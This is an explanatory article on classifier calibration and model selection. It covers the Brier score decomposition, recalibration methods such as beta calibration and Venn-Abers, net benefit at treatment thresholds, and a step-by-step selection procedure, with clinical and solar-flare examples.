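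Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, used CORP to find out why one classifier beat another. They trained logistic regressions on a language model's internal activations to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Some were trained on unanswerable questions with their passages, and others on the same questions with the passages removed. The researchers then recalibrated both kinds on the same data. For the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the Brier score on 1,312 new questions was 0.088 for classifiers trained with the passages and 0.106 for those trained without them. DSC was 0.167 and 0.152 respectively, while MCB differed by only 0.002, so most of the gap was in discrimination. The researchers caution that the isotonic fit can be optimistic, and they treat the decomposition as a description and the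 Brier score as the main result.

### When better calibration costs more than it gains

Resin uses the decomposition to re-examine a recommendation about recalibrating classifiers with more than two classes. Gupta and Ramdas, who judged the methods by calibration error alone, found in 2022 that histogram binning worked best when applied to each class separately, without then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Resin computed the Brier score and its parts for the predictions of the same seven image classifiers. These are the averages for CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories, with the scores multiplied by 100.

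| Recalibration method | MCB | DSC | Brier score | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 8.282 | 0.781 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning by class | 0.009 | 7.177 | 1.832 | 89.0% |
| Histogram binning, rescaled | 0.070 | 7.833 | 1.237 | 89.0% |
| Isotonic regression by class | 0.027 | 8.248 | 0.779 | 95.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, rescaled | 0.047 | 8.283 | 0.764 | 95.0% |

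Histogram binning by class has by far the lowest miscalibration, as Gupta and Ramdas reported. It improved calibration by 0.054 but worsened discrimination by 1.105, about twenty times as much, and more than doubled the share of misclassified images. Binning gives the same probability to many images that had different probabilities under the original model. Smoothed isotonic regression joins the steps with straight lines instead of leaving them flat, so different predictions stay different. It improved calibration without losing any discrimination and had the best Brier score.

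The size of the miscalibration term also depends on the kind of calibration measured. The figures in the table come from checking each class's probability separately. Resin repeated the analysis with a stricter version, which rescales the recalibrated probabilities to add up to 1 before scoring them. For histogram binning by class, MCB rose from 0.009 to 0.604 and DSC from 7.177 to 7.772, while the Brier score stayed at 1.832. The other methods' figures changed little.

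## Which model should be selected?

People who choose among classifiers mostly follow one of three rules, which lead to different choices between Models A and B. Some choose the model with the best discrimination, Model B, and recalibrate it. Some choose the model with the best proper score on held-out data, which is Model A if the predictions are not recalibrated first. Others choose the model that leads to the best decisions, which depends on the risk at which a doctor starts treatment.

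### Choosing by discrimination

The reason for this rule is that calibration is much easier to repair than discrimination. Manokhin calls discrimination "the hard part" and calibration "the fixable part". During training, a model learns to use features to tell cases apart, whereas a recalibration step works only on the model's output and cannot recover information that the output has lost. Berta and colleagues base their recalibration benchmark on the same fact, and the same four researchers subtitled an earlier paper "Refine, then calibrate".

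Manokhin applies the principle to each cell of his grid. He recommends recalibrating classifiers with high discrimination and poor calibration, such as XGBoost. He recommends retraining those with good calibration and low discrimination, including logistic regression and the SVM, because adjusting their probabilities can't help.

Solar flare forecasts show how much the rule can help. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four forecasts over 577 days, with an uncertainty of 0.211. The last column gives the Brier score minus the miscalibration (MCB), which is the score after recalibration on the same days.

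| Forecast | MCB | DSC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.158 |
| ASSA (Korea) | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.184 | 0.177 |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.193 | 0.159 |

MCSTAT has the worst Brier score of the four, but recalibration would put it well ahead of ASSA and almost level with SIDC. Discarding it because of its raw score would mean keeping a less informative forecast. The recalibrated scores are somewhat optimistic because the recalibration was fitted and evaluated on the same days.

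Calibration also tends to change when a model moves to a new setting. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women whose data were not used to develop it. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. A model chosen for its excellent calibration on one hospital's data may therefore be less well calibrated at another.

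### Whether recalibration can change the AUC

The rule assumes that recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks the cases. Manokhin states the proposition that the AUC stays the same if the recalibration map never decreases. In his proof, he argues that such a map preserves the order of every pair of cases.

The proposition holds for strictly increasing maps, which keep different predictions different and in the same order. But a map that never decreases can be flat in places, which makes different predictions equal. In the extreme case, the map turns every prediction into 0.2, which would reduce Model B to the class-prior model and lower its AUC from 0.781 to 0.5.

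A flat stretch can also raise the AUC. Suppose four cases have predictions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The two positives and two negatives form four pairs. The positive has the higher prediction in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. In the fourth, the positive has 0.4 and the negative has 0.6. Isotonic regression pools these two cases and gives both a prediction of 0.5. The tie counts as half, so the AUC rises to 3.5/4 = 0.875.

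The gap in the proof is its treatment of ties. Manokhin defines the AUC as the probability that the positive case scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as zero. Under that definition the AUC for the four cases stays at 0.75, but the constant map would have an AUC of 0, so the proposition still fails.

Isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the data used for fitting, because it pools cases only where the outcomes contradict the ranking. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the ROC curve then becomes its concave hull, the smallest concave curve lying on or above it, and they recommend this curve for comparing discrimination. On new cases, pooling raises the AUC if the model had ranked the pooled cases in the wrong order and lowers it if the order was right.

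This is a small problem for model selection, and it is easily solved by either computing the AUC before recalibration or recalibrating with a strictly increasing curve.

### Recalibration methods and their measured effects

Several methods compete with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by one number. Beta calibration fits

p′ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = a log p − b log(1 − p) + c

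If a and b are equal, this is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds. If both are 1 and c is 0, it leaves the predictions unchanged, so it can keep a well-calibrated model's predictions almost as they were. No choice of the two parameters in Platt scaling leaves every prediction unchanged when it is applied directly to probabilities.

Venn-Abers calibration, which Manokhin recommends, runs isotonic regression twice for each new case. It first adds the case to the calibration data with an outcome of 0 and takes the fitted probability for that case, p₀. Then it does the same with an outcome of 1 to get p₁. The two values form an interval, and a common way to merge them into one probability is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

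Suppose the four cases above are the calibration data and a new case has a prediction of 0.95. With an outcome of 0, the new case joins the positive at 0.9 in a pool that averages 1/2, so p₀ is 0.5. With an outcome of 1, it stays at the top, so p₁ is 1. The merged probability is 1/(1 − 0.5 + 1) = 0.67. Ordinary isotonic regression would have given 1 based on a single positive case, and the log-loss of that prediction is infinite if it is wrong.

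Manokhin and Grønhaug held out part of each training set, fitted the recalibration methods to that part and measured the change on the test folds. Averaged over all classifiers and datasets, Venn-Abers cut log-loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression increased it slightly. Beta calibration improved log-loss in 67% of instances, Venn-Abers in 63% and Platt scaling in about half. Venn-Abers, beta calibration and isotonic regression each cut the Brier score by about 4%.

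These averages combine classifiers with very different results. The table gives Manokhin's figures for Venn-Abers, and the brackets show the share of the 150 pairs of dataset and test fold that improved.

| Classifier | Change in log-loss | Change in Brier score | Change in \|Z\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −12.6% (84.7%) | −5.0% (66.7%) | −85.6% (96.0%) |
| LightGBM | −6.5% (63.3%) | −1.5% (43.3%) | −77.2% (86.0%) |
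| CatBoost | +2.1% (24.0%) | +2.2% (18.0%) | −32.4% (61.3%) |

For XGBoost, Manokhin gives a reduction of 10.8% in a second table, with the same share of improved pairs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Beta calibration did about as well in that table, with a reduction of 11.2%. Recalibration made CatBoost worse on both proper scores but improved its |Z|, so someone who looked only at |Z| would have wrongly approved it.

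Part of the harm probably comes from training the classifier on less data. Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that holding out a calibration set leaves fewer cases for training, so a change in the classifier's score mixes the effect of the smaller training set with that of recalibration. Venn-Abers lowered the AUC of all three classifiers by 0.6% or 0.7%, which could come from its flat stretches or from the smaller training set. All the methods lowered the AUC more often than they raised it, even beta calibration, whose curve normally preserves the ranking exactly, which suggests that the smaller training set contributed.

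Berta and colleagues avoid this mixture by applying every method to existing predictions. They measure the change in Brier score on the test set. The table gives the average improvement, multiplied by 100, with 95% intervals. The classical tabular models include logistic regression and tree ensembles, and the recent ones are newer neural networks and pre-trained models.

| Method | Classical tabular models | Recent tabular models | Image classifiers |
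|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.34 ± 0.39 | 0.25 ± 0.48 | 3.17 ± 1.50 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.30 ± 0.39 | 0.25 ± 0.48 | 3.39 ± 1.53 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 ± 0.39 | 0.05 ± 0.46 | 1.08 ± 1.15 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.28 ± 0.40 | 0.16 ± 0.48 | 3.48 ± 1.65 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 ± 0.43 | 0.15 ± 0.49 | 3.02 ± 1.37 |
| Ten bins with equal numbers of cases | −0.44 ± 0.49 | −0.30 ± 0.50 | 2.60 ± 1.42 |

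On tabular data, the average gains are a few thousandths of a Brier point, and every interval includes zero. The image classifiers gained about ten times as much, but in only 13 experiments. Berta and colleagues caution that the intervals are less informative than usual because the possible gain varies so much between models. Their rankings of the methods are clearer. Smooth curves beat step functions, and binning often worsened the Brier score while improving the calibration error.

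Recalibration therefore helps a badly calibrated model a lot, but it does almost nothing for a well-calibrated one and can make it slightly worse. Suppose we hold out 100 of the patients and replace each of a model's two predictions with the observed frequency among the 50 or so patients who received it. Chance errors in these frequencies add 0.0026 to Model B's expected Brier score, far less than the 0.031 it gains from recalibration. Model A has nothing to gain, and the errors add 0.0032 to its score. That is more than its resolution of 0.0025, so the recalibrated Model A would on average score slightly worse than a constant prediction of 0.2.

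Most of this evidence compares each classifier with an uncalibrated version of itself. It shows that recalibration can repair a model such as XGBoost, but it doesn't test whether choosing by AUC and then recalibrating produces better final models than choosing by score. In the head-to-head results Manokhin reports, the two rules would often have agreed. Among CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM, CatBoost had the best log-loss on 28 of the 30 datasets and the best AUC on 24.

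### Choosing by a proper score

Supporters of this second rule would object to selecting a model by its discrimination, because users receive probabilities. A proper score measures how good those probabilities are, including any damage from recalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues treat the forecast with the lowest average score as the best and use reliability diagrams, ROC curves and the score's decomposition to explain the result.

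Berta and colleagues make a good argument for judging recalibration by comparing proper scores before and after it. Replacing every prediction with the event frequency would give an excellent result on a calibration measure, but a proper score would reflect the loss of all discrimination.

The total score is also easier to estimate than its parts. On a test set, the average Brier score is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected score. Estimates of discrimination need a fitted curve or a choice of bins, and both tend to overstate how well the model discriminates.

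The rule can mislead people who score only the raw outputs, because they choose Model A over Model B and ASSA over MCSTAT. Most of the disagreement disappears if they also consider recalibrated versions of the models. Model B then wins with a Brier score of about 0.13, even with only 100 calibration cases. After perfect recalibration, the Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution, so ranking perfectly recalibrated models by Brier score is the same as ranking them by resolution.

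A smaller difference from the first rule remains, because the AUC and resolution can rank models differently. The AUC counts every pair of cases equally, however close their risks are, while resolution depends on how far apart the event frequencies are. Resolution is the better guide when users need probabilities.

The choice of score can still affect which model ranks higher. ASSA beats MCSTAT on the Brier score, but its average log-loss is infinite because it gave a probability of zero to an event that occurred. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest drawing a Murphy curve for each model, also called a Brier curve, which shows the loss at each threshold. Its height at a threshold of 0.5 is the share of cases misclassified. If one model's curve is nowhere above another's, that model is at least as good under every proper score and for every decision-maker. NOAA's curve is below ASSA's throughout.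 The curves of MCSTAT and ASSA cross, with MCSTAT better at thresholds up to about 0.3 and ASSA better above 0.5.

### Choosing by the decisions

When curves cross, the choice depends on the thresholds people use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that statistical measures cannot establish whether anyone should use a model. To decide this, they recommend comparing the model's net benefit with that of treating everyone and that of treating no one.

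The table gives the net benefit for the 1,000 patients at four treatment thresholds.

| Strategy | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 0.111 | 0 | −0.143 | −0.600 |
| Model A | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.156 | 0.113 | 0.057 | −0.120 |
| Model B after perfect recalibration | 0.156 | 0.113 | 0.057 | 0 |

Even before recalibration, Model B is better than Model A at every threshold between 2% and 38%. At these thresholds, a doctor would treat the same patients whether Model B predicted 0.63 or the correct 0.38. Between 38% and 63%, the error leads to needless treatment and Model A is better. At all other thresholds the two are equal. Model A's slightly lower Brier score therefore comes entirely from thresholds between 38% and 63%. Such thresholds would be strange for most treatments of a disease that affects 20% of the patients.

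Model A also changes no decisions at a threshold of 10%, because all its predictions are higher. A calibrated model is better than treating everyone or no one only if the threshold lies between its lowest and highest predictions, which for Model A are 15% and 25%. The class-prior model gives everyone the same prediction, so it never helps anyone decide whom to treat. The most practical test of a low-resolution model is to check whether the threshold falls within the range of its predictions.

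In the ADNEX study, 434 of the 894 women had a malignant tumour. Doctors use the model to choose between extensive and conservative surgery, often at a threshold of 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated. At this threshold, the model correctly flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.443. Extensive surgery for everyone would have had a net benefit of 0.428. Compared with that strategy, the model spared 296 women an unnecessary extensive operation but missed 20 malignant tumours. At nine to one, avoiding 296 operations is worth as much as treating about 33 malignant tumours, so the model's overall advantage is equivalent to treating about 13 more. Although its probabilities were too low, the model had a higher net benefit than extensive surgery for everyone or for no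 one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians considered reasonable.

Recalibrating ADNEX improved every strictly proper measure that Van Calster and colleagues computed, but markedly worsened its classification accuracy and F1 score, another common measure of yes-or-no predictions. They warn against choosing models by such measures, which don't reflect the relative harm of false positives and false negatives implied by the 10% threshold.

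The rule also depends on what kind of decision the model supports. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that people can make independently for each case from those with a limited number of places. If a clinic can follow up exactly 500 patients, only the ranking matters, so calibration is irrelevant to choosing the model. When places are limited, they recommend measures of the top-ranked cases if the number of places is known, and the AUC if it varies. For independent decisions, they recommend net benefit if the threshold is known, and otherwise the Brier score or log-loss, restricted to plausible thresholds.

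Choosing a model by net benefit requires a threshold, but the people who build a model often don't know all its uses. Net benefit also depends only on which side of the threshold each prediction falls, so it ignores most of the information in the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues themselves consider proper scores more interesting for selecting and comparing models than for judging a single one. That suggests using proper scores to shortlist models and net benefit to check the one selected.

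### A selection procedure

The following steps combine the three rules.

1. **Write down the use.** Decide whether users will act on each case separately or fill a fixed number of places, and which thresholds are plausible. If only the ranking matters, compare the models by AUC or by their top-ranked cases and skip the recalibration.

2. **Include simple and flexible candidates.** The class-prior model belongs on the list because real forecasts lose to it. Dimitriadis and colleagues evaluated one economist's forecasts of US recessions two quarters ahead, which scored 0.207 when a constant forecast would have scored 0.177. Add a logistic regression with scaled features, a penalty and separate 0-or-1 features for categories, and at least one flexible model, such as gradient-boosted trees. Tune them all with similar care.

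3. **Recalibrate every candidate the same way.** Beta calibration and Platt scaling on the log-odds are sensible defaults. Cross-validation reduces the loss of training data, because every case can serve for both training and recalibration, though never for both in the same model. Keep the original version of each model as a candidate too, since recalibration harms some of the best ones.

4. **Compare proper scores on new cases.** Use the same test cases for all the models and report an interval for each difference in score. For 1,000 patients, Model A's lead over the original Model B is well within the noise, but the lead of the recalibrated Model B over Model A is 0.030 with a standard error of 0.004, which is decisive. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class, and note that comparing the calibration of models often takes more.

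5. **Inspect the components.** A large miscalibration term after recalibration suggests that the recalibration curve has the wrong shape or that the test data differ from the training data. If the leading models have similar scores but different components, prefer the one with higher discrimination if someone will keep recalibrating it, and the better-calibrated one if nobody will.

6. **Check the thresholds in use.** Compute the net benefit of the leading models across the plausible range and compare it with treating everyone and no one. A model with the best overall score may still be useless in that range.

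If there are many candidates, the winner's score will overstate its performance, because it won partly because of luck. A final estimate needs cases that were not used to choose the model.

### When a calibrated low-resolution model is the right choice

The procedure will sometimes select logistic regression, or even the class-prior model, and that can be the correct result.

Small samples are one reason to choose a simpler model. A flexible model trained on a few hundred cases learns chance patterns along with real ones, and holding out data for recalibration makes this worse. There is little direct evidence at this scale, because the tasks in Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark start at about 500 cases. But the arithmetic of small calibration sets indirectly supports the choice, as do the clinical comparisons in which logistic regression performed about as well as machine learning.

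A low-resolution model can also be reasonable when the features contain little information about the outcome, because calibrated predictions should then stay close to the base rate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, no team beat the organisers' benchmarks at predicting job training, so a more complicated model would have added complexity without improving the predictions. Whoever selects the model should still check whether any predictions cross a threshold that matters for the decision. If none do, the model cannot support that decision, however well calibrated it is.

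The last reason to choose the simpler model is that the difference in score may be within the noise. If the interval for the difference between logistic regression and boosted trees includes zero and is narrow, choosing the simpler model loses little. If it includes zero but is wide, it remains unclear which model scores better, and the choice can reasonably be based on computing time. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests, the two pre-trained models TabPFN and TabICL nearly always took the most computing time to make predictions, and Venn-Abers calibration raised the average classifier's prediction time by 140%.

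A flexible model is worth the extra effort when, on the same features, it outperforms the calibrated low-resolution model by more than noise would explain. One can then deploy the flexible model, recalibrating it if necessary, or add the missing interactions and nonlinear terms to the logistic regression. Adding these terms may recover most of the difference while keeping the model easier to explain.

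If several well-tuned flexible models do no better than logistic regression on a large dataset, the limit is more likely to be the features than the model. Retraining, as Manokhin advises, would not help in this case. Van Calster and colleagues take poor discrimination as a sign that modellers should look for other predictors. At the clinic that never recorded the scans, no model could achieve a resolution above 0.0025, but recording the scans would raise that limit to 0.0358.
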